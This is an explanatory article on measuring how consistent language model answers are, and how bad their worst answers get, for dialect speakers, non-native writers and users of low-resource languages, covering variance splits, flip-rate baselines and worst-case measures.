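# Consistency and tail quality of language model answers across user populations

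## What does it mean for answers to be erratic rather than just worse?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to answer questions, translate, summarise and write code. Some users write in standard English, and others write in a dialect, in English they learned as adults, or in a language that rarely appears online. Whether they all get equally good answers is a question of fairness, which researchers usually study by comparing averages, such as the share of questions a model gets right for each group.

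A model can also treat two groups unequally when its answers to both are equally good on average. One group may get steady, middling answers while the other gets mostly excellent answers and a few very bad ones. The second group's answers are erratic, so a user can't judge from one good answer how good the next will be. Consistency is, roughly, how well a model's answers agree with one another, although Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, found that researchers share no single definition and sometimes use contradictory ones. Tail quality is the quality of the worst answers a group receives, for example the worst tenth.

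### Why one question has many answers

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. One unusual draw near the beginning can change everything after it. The same question therefore has many possible answers, and users who ask it get answers of varying quality.

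Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each token. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature gives less likely tokens more of a chance. Even at temperature 0, the same prompt often produces different outputs, although Cohere's help page for developers, *Temperature*, says the output will always be the same. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

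The cause was the load on the server. A server processes many people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. This produces tiny rounding differences, which can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran somewhat slower. The earlier differences hadn't made the answers wrong, since Queens is part of New York City, and different wording need not mean different quality.

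Ordinary chatbot users seldom see a temperature setting, and some developers can no longer change it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature from their requests, and Anthropic returns an error for any value except the default on the older Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

### Two groups with the same average

Suppose that judges score ten answers for each of two groups of users, on a scale from 1 to 10.

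| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 2, 1 |
| Mean | 7 | 7 |
| Median | 7 | 8 |
| Variance | 0.2 | 8 |
| Mean of the two worst answers | 6.5 | 1.5 |

The two groups have the same mean score, but B has the higher median. When every A answer is paired with every B answer, the B answer is better in 68 of the 100 pairs, worse in 21 and tied in 11. Someone who tried the system once or twice for each group would probably conclude that B gets the better service.

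Variance measures spread as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. B's variance is forty times A's, but variance does not show the direction of the spread, because an answer far above the mean raises it as much as one equally far below. Quantiles show the direction. A quantile is the score below which a given share of the answers falls. The median is the 50 percent quantile, and the 10 percent quantile marks off the worst tenth. The answers beyond such a cutoff form the tail. The harm to B's users comes from its lower tail, where two answers average 1.5, compared with 6.5 for A.

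Ten answers are too few for a comparison, since two bad ones could be chance and tail measures need much more data than means do. Real groups may also differ in both average and spread. A lower average can bring a wider spread, so researchers need a formal way to split the variance before they can call a group's answers unusually unstable.

### Three populations

Most of the research on this subject concerns three user populations, meaning groups of users who share a way of writing or speaking.

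Dialect speakers are one such population. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular grammar. In African American English (AAE), for example, "she be working" means that she works regularly, while "she working" means that she is at work now. Standard American English (SAE) marks a similar distinction with different verb forms, "she works" and "she is working". SAE is one variety among several, the one that schools and publishers adopted. A model that treats "she be working" as a failed attempt at SAE has misread a well-formed AAE sentence.

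Non-native writers' departures from the standard often have a pattern too. For example, Russian and Mandarin have no articles, so speakers of those languages tend to drop "the" and "a" in English. But the patterns depend on the writer's first language and change as the writer becomes more fluent, so non-native writers are a much more mixed population than the speakers of one dialect.

Another group is users of low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models. The world has more than 7,000 languages, yet 73 percent of the popular training datasets are mainly or wholly English, according to figures Novikova and colleagues collected. They add that word order and word endings may make some languages harder for models to handle consistently, even with equal amounts of data. The overwhelming majority of consistency studies also use English.

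The three populations overlap. A person in Lagos may write to a chatbot in both Yoruba and Nigerian English, which has regular features of its own whether or not the speaker learned another language first.

### Where the variation comes from

Four things could separate group B's 9s from its 1s, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest form of erratic behavior is run-to-run variability, where a user sends the same prompt again and gets a different answer. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) tested this by running each prompt ten times. On a question about recommended file permissions in Linux, two runs of Gemini 3.1 scored 9 or higher for quality, yet one advised stricter settings for private data and the other kept the looser defaults. Either answer would be acceptable on its own, but a user who saw both would not know whether to change the permissions.

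Some tests find very little variation of this kind. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested models on Scrum, a method of managing software projects, and found that no model's overall accuracy varied by more than 1.6 percentage points over five runs. This is only partly reassuring, because overall accuracy can stay steady while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. A model can also be consistent by giving the same wrong answer in every run.

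Wording variability is the variation in a model's answers when the same request is phrased differently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. They ran every task five times unchanged and also in five rewordings, much as "end my plan" rewords "cancel my subscription". Models differed widely in how much rewording lowered their performance, although most handled simulated technical faults well. Wording variability matters especially for the three populations because they routinely phrase things differently from SAE writers.

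A model can also be reliably good at some questions and reliably bad at others. If it always gave sound advice on cooking and always got tenancy law wrong, its scores would vary a great deal between questions (between-question spread), yet resending a question would change nothing. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish such a model from one that fails at random just as often. Instability can also cluster on particular questions. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its prompts 20 times and found most models steady overall. Agreement between runs fell below 90 percent for 422 of 2,758 combinations of model and question, and Llama-3 alone accounted for 71.8 percent of those.

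The last source is the users themselves, since no two members of a group write alike. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) roughly compares this source with run-to-run variability by having language models play users in free conversation with the models under test. Two runs reached the same verdict 79.1 percent of the time with the same simulated user and about 73 percent of the time with different ones, so most of the disagreement came from chance. Real people probably differ from each other more than simulated users do, so the 73 percent figure may overstate the systems' consistency.

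If B's ten scores belong to ten different people, the two lowest might be chance failures that anyone in the group could get one time in five. Or they might belong to two people whom the model fails every time. The scores would be the same either way, so only repeated answers for each person could distinguish the two cases.

### Why unpredictability is a harm of its own

People can learn where an AI consistently fails and work around it. The best evidence is an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), in which online workers had to spot defective objects on an imaginary assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also press a button that solved the task for no reward. Marvin's mistakes followed a hidden rule. For one worker, Marvin failed on small circles.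 This worker at first distrusted it only on small red circles, wrongly accepted its advice on small blue ones, and needed about 45 rounds to work out that colour was irrelevant. After that, the worker made the best choice every time.

The researchers then made the mistakes less regular. When Marvin failed only on objects that fitted the rule, the share of workers choosing the best action climbed towards 100 percent, even if it failed on just 70 percent of those objects. When Marvin failed on 85 percent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 percent of all the others, that share stayed close to half. This may be partly because workers had less money to gain by learning. With errors on both kinds of object, trusting Marvin on the safer ones earned an average of 1 cent a time instead of 4. Still, the result fits what one would expect of group B, whose users see eight decent answers in ten,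 come to trust the system, and get no warning of the other two.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a paper on explainable AI, describes experiments with game-playing AIs that researchers built to fail in specific situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left corner and there was an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood the flaw lured the enemy elsewhere. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better teammate than a more capable but complicated one.

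Users don't always learn a model's weakness, even when it is consistent. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people judged videos of blood vessels with an AI assistant, which the researchers had tuned in some conditions to make one kind of error more often than another. Afterwards, 72 percent disagreed or were unsure when asked if they knew what types of errors it made. A weakness has to be noticeable as well as regular for users to learn it, and Marvin's small circles were much easier to notice than a tendency towards one kind of error.

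Surprising failures do not necessarily put people off. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool draw diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it. Bids fell from 27 cents after one error in ten to 21 cents after five in ten. Whether the errors fell on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference (23 cents against 25), although the researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to be more off-putting. This counts against the idea that users are especially averse to odd patterns of failure. It is weaker evidence about random failure, because both patterns followed the difficulty of the task and were about equally easy to spot. If people do not reduce their use of a tool after a surprising error, they remain exposed to the next one.

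Erratic treatment is also objectionable for a reason unrelated to learning. A person whose treatment depends on chance has a grievance even if the group does well on average. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as likely and unlikely to repay a loan. For some individuals, the prediction changed so much from one trained version to another that the decision was effectively arbitrary. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) adds that this arbitrariness can grow while accuracy and the usual scores for fairness between groups look good. These studies compared separately trained classifiers, not repeated answers from one chatbot, but the same objection applies to chatbots.

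### The case for worrying about the average first

It is reasonable to doubt that B is worse off than A, and the case for preferring steady answers is weaker still when the steady group's answers are clearly worse. Suppose all ten of group C's answers score a poor 4. B's users get a good answer eight times out of ten, and most people would surely rather be in B. For many everyday requests, such as a birthday message or a recipe, a rare bad answer wastes a minute, while getting worse answers every day wastes far more time over a year.

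Diaz (2024), writing about search engines and recommendation systems in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, traces this disagreement to ethics. Averaging is utilitarian because it adds up everyone's benefit regardless of who receives it. Judging a system by its worst result follows the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people ignorant of their own place in society would choose the arrangement with the best worst outcome. A system that gives three users benefits of 1, 0 and 0 has a higher average (0.33) than one that gives each of them 0.3, but the second is better under Rawls's principle because it leaves nobody with nothing. Diaz recommends using worst-case measures to supplement averages, not replace them.

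The tail matters beyond its effect on the mean when harm grows faster than the score falls, as with a wrong drug dose or a missed legal deadline. If harm is proportional to the drop in score, so that falling from 9 to 1 does exactly twice the damage of falling from 9 to 5, the mean already captures it. Rabanser and colleagues make a related distinction between assistants and autonomous systems. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful while a person checks its work, but unacceptable when nobody does.

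Erratic answers have one advantage over steadily poor ones, because a user who tries again may get a better answer. If group B's bad answers come from chance alone, the risk of two in a row is 4 percent, whereas group C gets answers that score 4 however many times it asks. Retrying helps only users who recognise a bad answer, and people often ask a question because they can't judge the answer themselves.

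## How can extra instability be told apart from lower accuracy?

Retrying helps a user only if chance caused the bad answer, and an ordinary test can't show whether it did. In such a test, the model answers each question once, and the result is its accuracy, the share of questions it got right. If a model scores 90 percent for one group and 80 percent for another, it may fail at random more often for the second group, or there may be more questions that it always gets wrong for that group.

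### Why lower accuracy brings more variance

Many tests score an answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the share of right answers is m, the variance of these scores is m(1 − m), which is 0.09 at 90 percent accuracy, 0.16 at 80 percent and 0.25 at 50 percent. Above 50 percent accuracy, a less accurate group therefore has higher variance, whatever the reason for its errors. Below 50 percent, variance falls as accuracy falls, and a group with 20 percent accuracy has the same variance, 0.16, as one with 80 percent.

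Accuracy determines the variance of right-or-wrong scores, so comparing that variance between groups adds nothing to comparing accuracy. Groups A and B could have the same mean of 7 and still differ fortyfold in variance because judges scored their answers from 1 to 10 rather than as right or wrong.

### Splitting the variance

Call p the model's chance of answering one particular question correctly. A rule of statistics, the law of total variance, divides the variance into two parts:

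m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

Both parts are calculated over all the questions in the test. The run-to-run variability is the average of p(1 − p), and the between-question spread is the variance of p. The first equals m minus the average of p², and the second equals the average of p² minus m², so their sum is m − m².

Three models with 80 percent accuracy can divide the same 0.16 quite differently.

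| Chance of a right answer | Run-to-run variability | Between-question spread | Questions on which two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every question | 0.16 | 0 | 32% |
| 1 on half the questions, 0.6 on the other half | 0.12 | 0.04 | 24% |
| 1 on four fifths of the questions, 0 on the rest | 0 | 0.16 | 0% |

Each model scores about 80 percent on a single run of the test, so only repeated runs can tell them apart. Retrying after a wrong answer succeeds four times out of five with the first model and never with the third.

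Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applied this identity to language model tests on a large scale. Other researchers report the same split as the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. It is 0, 0.25 and 1 for the three models in the table. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends this measure for tests of AI agents. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found intraclass correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 on a test of code writing, so chance accounted for 5 to 41 percent of the variance.

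Researchers have to estimate p by sending each question several times, and the overall score is a poor substitute. If p is 0.8 on each of 500 questions, two runs differ on about a third of the questions, yet the overall score is typically within 2 percentage points of 80. Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions and found that estimates of run-to-run noise based on the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on the results for each question.

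Using only a few runs also biases the estimate. If a researcher sends each question twice and puts the observed success rates into p(1 − p), the result is on average half the true value. With five runs, it is four-fifths of the true value. The missing variance is then wrongly counted as variation between questions. Multiplying by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs, corrects the error. A study that ran one group's prompts more often than another's and skipped this correction would find a difference in stability caused by the unequal number of runs.

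The split also depends on the model's settings. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of how well models understand code, and found that run-to-run noise exceeded between-question noise at temperature 0.8. At 0.2, between-question noise was larger, although the total hardly changed. Groups can therefore be compared only at the same settings, preferably those that real users get. Novikova and colleagues warn that testing at a high temperature can overstate inconsistency, because the model then produces words it normally wouldn't.

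Researchers can separate the variance of p among phrasings of one question from the variance among questions only if a test contains several phrasings of each question. If the test includes only "she be working", a model that fails on that phrasing but not on "she works regularly" looks like a model that does poorly on the question in any wording.

### Bias, variance and noise

The idea of splitting a gap between groups in this way goes back to Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*. They studied programs that predicted people's income, deaths in intensive care and the ratings in book reviews. Suppose that engineers train such a program many times, each time on a different random sample of data, and note the majority prediction for each person. The program's errors then have three sources:

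- Bias is the error that arises when the majority prediction differs from the best prediction anyone could make from the available information.
- Variance is the error that arises when individual versions of the program depart from the majority prediction.
- Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction would make, because the available information does not settle the outcome.

A group's error rate is the sum of its bias, variance and noise, and the gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in each. These differences can cancel, so one group may have higher variance and lower bias than another but the same error rate. When they do not cancel, the remedy depends on which component differs. Collecting more training examples may shrink a difference in variance, and a more flexible model may help with a difference in bias. Reducing a difference in noise requires more information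 about each person.

For right-or-wrong predictions, variance counts as negative in the sum wherever the majority prediction is wrong, because a version that departs from a wrong majority is right. Stabilising a group's answers can therefore lower their accuracy. For example, if a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly three times in ten, a version that always gave the model's usual answer would never get it right.

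This split does not carry over directly to chatbots. Chen and colleagues measured variance across retrained programs, whereas chatbot users see variation in the output of one trained model. Bias and noise are also hard to separate because the best possible predictor is usually unknown, as Cooper and colleagues point out. Researchers can avoid this problem by using tests with agreed answers and assuming that noise is zero. That assumption is less safe for dialect prompts, because a clumsy translation can make a question too ambiguous for any model to answer reliably.

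In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to a single fixed model by drawing at least 30 answers to most questions. They calculated what share of the total error came from variance, and called this share error-incoherence. In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, it was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the trend was noisy and, if anything, ran the other way.

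Two groups that ask questions of different difficulty could therefore differ in error-incoherence even if dialect had no effect. A fair comparison has to ask the model the same questions in both dialects. On two of the multiple-choice tests, the researchers also changed the worked examples in the prompt from one sample to the next, so the variance they measured there combines run-to-run variability with variability due to wording.

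### Comparing groups with different accuracy

After measuring run-to-run variability, researchers still have to decide how much of it a less accurate group would show anyway. Wang offers a rough benchmark. In the tests he examined, the success rates of questions followed the Beta(m, 1 − m) distribution quite closely. Under that distribution, run-to-run variability makes up exactly half of the total variance at any level of accuracy. The table applies this benchmark to a group with 90 percent accuracy and one with 80 percent.

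| Measure | 90% accuracy | 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variability, average of p(1 − p) | 0.045 | 0.08 |
| Questions on which two runs differ | 9% | 16% |
| Outcome consistency (Rabanser and colleagues) | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Run-to-run share of total variance | 50% | 50% |
| Run-to-run share of error (as in Hägele and colleagues) | 45% | 40% |

Rabanser and colleagues measure the outcome consistency of AI agents as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, which equals 1 minus four times the run-to-run variability. This measure always divides the variability by 0.25, its largest possible value, and does not adjust for a group's accuracy. The share of error, here in a squared-error version, divides the variability by 1 − m instead, so it tends to fall as accuracy falls. On the same data, outcome consistency makes the less accurate group look less stable, the share of error makes it look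 more stable, and the share of total variance shows no difference.

All of these results are correct. Users in the less accurate group do get contradictory answers almost twice as often, which is what matters to them. But the share of total variance is the better measure for a researcher who wants to know whether the model is more unstable than its lower accuracy would explain. Even that is only a convention, because a less accurate group's questions may not follow the same curve.

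Comparing the same question across language varieties is more informative. If the probability of a correct answer, p, falls from 1 in Standard American English (SAE) to 0.6 in a dialect, the answer has become unstable, whereas a fall from 1 to 0 means it has become consistently wrong. The group's accuracy falls in both cases.

Asking the same questions in both varieties also reduces the effect of chance. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50 percent must differ by 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant, if the analysis ignores that both answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question and averaging over many runs typically lowers the threshold to 2 to 4 points. The same logic applies to one model that answers every question in two varieties.

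### Aptitude and unreliability

Another approach compares a model's best and worst attempts at the same task. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 600 tasks such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems. The models received each task either in full at the start or in pieces over several turns, from a user played by another language model. The researchers ran each version ten times and scored each result from 0 to 100. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

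Their worked example shows that the same 30-point drop in average score can come from lower aptitude or from higher unreliability. A model averages 90 percent on ten tasks when it gets the full instructions and 60 percent when it gets them in pieces. If it now succeeds every time on six tasks and never on the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it instead succeeds six or seven times out of ten on nine of the tasks, its aptitude stays at 90 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 90.

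In the experiment, average performance fell by 39 percent when instructions came in pieces. Aptitude fell by only 16 percent, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. The gap between the best and worst attempts at the same task averaged about 50 points.

Lower accuracy alone would have caused some of that rise. Laban and Hayashi summarize the drop in accuracy as about 90 to 65 percent, which for right-or-wrong scores raises the total variance from 0.09 to 0.23. The small fall in aptitude is better evidence of extra instability, because it shows that the models could still do most of the tasks they sometimes failed.

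However, quantiles can hide large differences in accuracy when scores are only 0 or 100, as they were for four of the six types of task. If a model's successes on such a task fell from eight in ten runs to two, its aptitude and unreliability would both still be 100. The simulated user could also phrase things differently in each run, so unreliability here includes some variation from wording as well as chance.

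Newer models show a similar pattern. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the same measures to ten models that looked up documents before answering, with five runs per question. In one of its two set-ups, unreliability rose by 5.1 to 7.8 points for all ten models when information came in pieces, and aptitude fell for eight. According to the paper, a model whose average holds steady may still have become less reliable.

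Neither study compared groups of users. Researchers could use the method to do so by replacing full instructions with SAE prompts and piecemeal instructions with dialect prompts, as long as they also report the success rate for each task.

### Measuring how much answers differ

The measures so far need a score for every answer. Others need only the answers, which makes them useful when there is no agreed correct answer. Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, used several of these measures to test models in 15 languages.

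Agreement between runs is the share of runs that give the most common answer. Answer entropy, measured in bits, also depends on how the remaining answers are spread. To calculate it, researchers multiply each answer's share of the runs by the base-2 logarithm of that share, add up the results and reverse the sign. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit. If eight runs out of ten give answer A, agreement is 0.8 whatever the other two give. Entropy is 0.72 bits if both give B, and 0.92 bits if one gives B and the other C.

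Neither agreement nor entropy depends on whether an answer is right. A model that gives the same wrong legal deadline ten times out of ten has perfect agreement and zero entropy. Ioannou and colleagues found that English answers were generally more stable than those in other languages, but not always more accurate. They tested two small Llama models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since surpassed all four.

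Entropy is also tied to accuracy. A question that the model always gets right has zero entropy, so a group with more such questions will tend to have a lower average. The highest possible entropy also depends on the test. It is 1 bit for a true-or-false question and 2 bits for a question with four options. With five runs, it cannot exceed about 2.3 bits, however many answers are possible. Groups should therefore get the same questions and the same number of runs.

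Free text causes a different problem, because almost every answer is worded differently. Thinking Machines' 80 versions of the answer about Richard Feynman would count as 80 different answers, although the entropy of the birthplace alone was 0.07 bits. Semantic entropy, which Novikova and colleagues mention as a recent alternative, groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. The result depends on how well the grouping works.

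Text-similarity scores compare answers in pairs and average the results. A common one, ROUGE-1, measures how many words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. "You can appeal within 30 days" scores 0.83 against "You can appeal within 90 days", which contradicts it, but only 0.43 against "The deadline for an appeal is 30 days", which agrees with it. This could distort comparisons between groups, because if a model answers AAE prompts sometimes in AAE and sometimes in SAE, word overlap will fall even when the advice is always the same. Newer scores compare meaning instead of words, but Novikova and colleagues note that automatic measures still miss some distinctions and recommend adding human judgement.

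### Why flip rates need a baseline

The simplest test for a dialect effect is to ask each question once in SAE and once in the dialect and count how often the answer changes. This flip rate is easy to misread because some answers would change even if dialect had no effect. If the model has a 0.8 chance of answering each question correctly in both varieties, 32 percent of its answers will flip between right and wrong.

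A common shortcut is to keep only the questions that the model answered correctly in SAE and count how many it still gets right in the dialect. This makes instability harder to tell apart from lower accuracy. The SAE score on these questions is 100 percent by construction, but some of the answers were lucky, so accuracy is expected to fall on a second attempt even with the same prompt. The expected fall is the average of p(1 − p) divided by m, where p is the chance of a correct answer to a given question and m is the average of p. If p is 0.8 for every question, the fall is 20 percentage points. If p varies around the same average and run-to-run variability is half of the total variance, the fall is 10 points.

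Researchers can correct for this by sending the original SAE prompts again and subtracting the resulting fall in accuracy from the fall seen with the dialect. Suppose accuracy on the selected questions is 85 percent in the dialect and 90 percent when the SAE prompts are repeated. The dialect then accounts for only 5 points of the 15-point fall.

This baseline varies greatly between models. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gave three GPT models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions both unchanged and with the options reordered. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used 150 tasks in which a model must call the right software tool. It ran the tasks repeatedly at temperature 0, and also made harmless changes to the prompts, such as adding a reminder to use the tools.

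| Model | Change to the prompt | Results that differed, same prompt | Results that differed, changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Options reordered | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Options reordered | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Options reordered | 16.8% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Request reworded | about 0.1% | about 2.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Request reworded | about 1% | about 1% |
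| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Request reworded | about 1.3% | about 3.5% |

The figures for the Llama and Gemini models are converted from the correlations and spreads that Chen and colleagues published. They report that rewording has 11 to 58 times the effect of rerunning. That ratio exaggerates the difference because it compares the spread across single tasks with the spread of whole-test scores, which is naturally much smaller.

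Ordinary run-to-run variability accounted for nearly all the apparent effect of reordering on the GPT models, but almost none of the effect of rewording on Llama 3.1 8B. Among the GPT models, only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers clearly more often when the order changed than when it stayed the same. A baseline from one model or test therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

The baseline must also use the same number of attempts. Across four different orders, GPT-6 Luna changed its answer at least once on 34.2 percent of questions. Comparing that figure with the 16.8 percent for two identical prompts would greatly overstate the effect of order, because four attempts give an answer more chances to change than two.

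Accuracy also affects flip rates. If the answer to a question flips, at least one of the answers must be wrong, so with two attempts per question and 95 percent accuracy, answers can flip on at most 10 percent of questions. Ok and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate in tests of 41 open models, and the limit that accuracy sets on flips explains only part of the correlation. Answers also tended to flip when the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. But a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question never flips on it, and one method of reducing flips worked partly by making models repeat the same wrong answer.

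Repeating the dialect prompts as well as the SAE prompts shows whether the dialect makes a model's answers unstable or consistently wrong on some questions. Suppose a model is always right in SAE, but half of its answers become wrong in the dialect. Repeating the SAE prompts produces no flips, which shows that the dialect caused the errors but not whether they would recur. If two runs of the dialect prompts also differ on half the questions, the model has an even chance of answering each question correctly in the dialect. If the two runs never differ, the model fails on the same half of the questions each time.

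Even with a good baseline, keeping only the questions that the model got right in SAE can reveal losses in the dialect but not gains. For example, a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt might get 80 of 100 questions right in each variety. Its 80 correct answers in the dialect might cover 60 of the questions it got right in SAE and all 20 it got wrong. On the selected questions, accuracy falls from 100 percent in SAE to 75 percent in the dialect, and repeating the SAE prompts doesn't change that. On the full set, accuracy is 80 percent in both.

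## How is the worst end of a group's answers measured?

Accuracy and flip rates weight every wrong answer equally, so a recipe with too much salt and a medicine dose ten times too high each count as one error. Measuring tail quality requires scores that separate poor answers from dangerous ones.

### Five measures on one set of scores

Suppose that a model answers five requests from one group of users, four times each, and judges score the answers from 1 to 10.

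| Request | Scores | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing a passport | 8, 10, 8, 9 | 8 |
| Applying for a job | 9, 7, 8, 8 | 7 |
| Disputing a rent increase | 8, 3, 8, 7 | 3 |
| Cooking a stew | 9, 8, 10, 9 | 8 |
| Dosing a painkiller | 6, 7, 1, 5 | 1 |

The mean is 7.4. If a score below 6 counts as a harmful failure, the same 20 scores give these results:

| Measure | Formula | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
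| 10 percent quantile | Lowest score x such that at least 10% of answers score x or less | 3 | How good is an answer at the edge of the worst tenth? |
| Worst-tenth mean | Sum of the lowest n/10 scores, divided by n/10 | 2 | How bad is the worst tenth on average? |
| Share below a harm threshold | Number of scores below the threshold, divided by n | 15% | How often does a user get a harmful answer? |
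| Chance that all of k runs succeed | Average of pᵏ over requests | 60% for k = 4 | Can a user rely on the model every time? |
| Worst score over paraphrases | Average over requests of the lowest score | 5.4 | How good is the answer to an unluckily phrased request? |

In finance, the quantile is called value at risk, and the worst-tenth mean is an example of conditional value at risk. The quantile does not depend on how bad the scores below it are. If the painkiller answer that scored 1 had scored 3, the quantile would still be 3, but the worst-tenth mean would rise from 2 to 3. The share below a threshold is the easiest measure to explain, but it depends on the choice of threshold. Counting only scores below 5 as harmful would reduce the share from 15 to 10 percent.

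For the fourth measure, p is the chance that one answer to a given request succeeds. All four answers succeeded on three of the five requests, which gives 60 percent. If every request had the same 85 percent chance of success, the result would be 0.85⁴, or 52 percent, so for the same average success rate, the measure is higher when failures cluster on a few requests. With k = 2, researchers can use every pair of runs. Both answers succeed in half of the pairs for the rent request and a sixth of the pairs for the painkiller request, so the average over all five requests is 73 percent.

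These measures add little when answers are scored only as right or wrong. If a group's accuracy is below 90 percent, its worst tenth is all wrong answers and the worst-tenth mean is 0. Above 90 percent, the worst-tenth mean is 1 − 10(1 − m), where m is the accuracy, so it adds no information beyond the accuracy itself.

The single lowest score has a similar problem. Diaz found that 83 percent of the systems entered in a 2021 search-engine contest tied on their worst result, because nearly every system fails completely on some query. A rule called leximin compares two systems on their worst results, then on their second worst if those tie, and so on. It gives a ranking but not a score. One system that ranked 6th by average ranked 36th under leximin. Another measure, from earlier search-engine contests, is the average of the worst score, the mean of the worst two, the mean of the worst three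 and so on up to the mean of the worst quarter. It gives 2.8 for the 20 scores above.

### The worst of several phrasings

The fifth measure treats the four answers to each request as answers to four phrasings of it. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) introduced it as "worst prompt performance" in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request in a chatbot test, then checked and revised these by hand to keep the meaning the same and the English fluent. An LLM judge compared seven models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

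Llama-2-70B-chat had an average win rate of 29 percent. Its win rate was 55 percent when counting only the best phrasing of each request and 9 percent when counting only the worst. Larger Llama models had higher averages but were no more consistent across phrasings. Newer models have since replaced all seven models tested, so the results mainly illustrate the method.

The worst phrasing differed from model to model. The same phrasing was the worst for all the Llama models in only 2 percent of cases, and almost never for all seven models. Researchers therefore can't use one list of risky phrasings for every model. The models were also poor at identifying the worst phrasing. When Cao and colleagues showed four of them the best and worst phrasings of a request and asked which would get the better answer, the most accurate model was right 59 percent of the time.

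The worst score drops sharply as more phrasings are tested. For Llama-2-70B-chat, it averaged 29 with one phrasing, 21 with two, 14 with five and 10 with ten. If a study used ten phrasings for dialect speakers and five for SAE speakers, the dialect speakers would appear worse off even if the model answered both groups equally well.

The minimum score across phrasings also reflects chance. A model that succeeded 80 percent of the time regardless of wording would still fail on at least one of eleven phrasings for 91 percent of requests. As with flip rates, repeating one phrasing eleven times gives a baseline for the effect of chance.

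Cao and colleagues left out flawed prompts because they expected those to get worse answers, so their measure covers only fluent standard English. To apply it to AAE speakers or non-native writers, a study would need several phrasings of each request that people in those populations would write.

### Finding the worst-served group

The simplest way to compare groups is to calculate the same measure for each and report either the lowest result or the difference between the highest and lowest, called the worst-group gap. The gap depends on the measure. Groups A and B both had a mean score of 7, so their gap is 0 on the mean, but it is 5 on the average of each group's two worst answers.

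A worst-group gap covers only the groups on the researchers' list. A model might serve AAE speakers and older users adequately on average but fail older AAE speakers, and nobody would notice unless the list included that combination. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) examined a program that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and found that its errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone.

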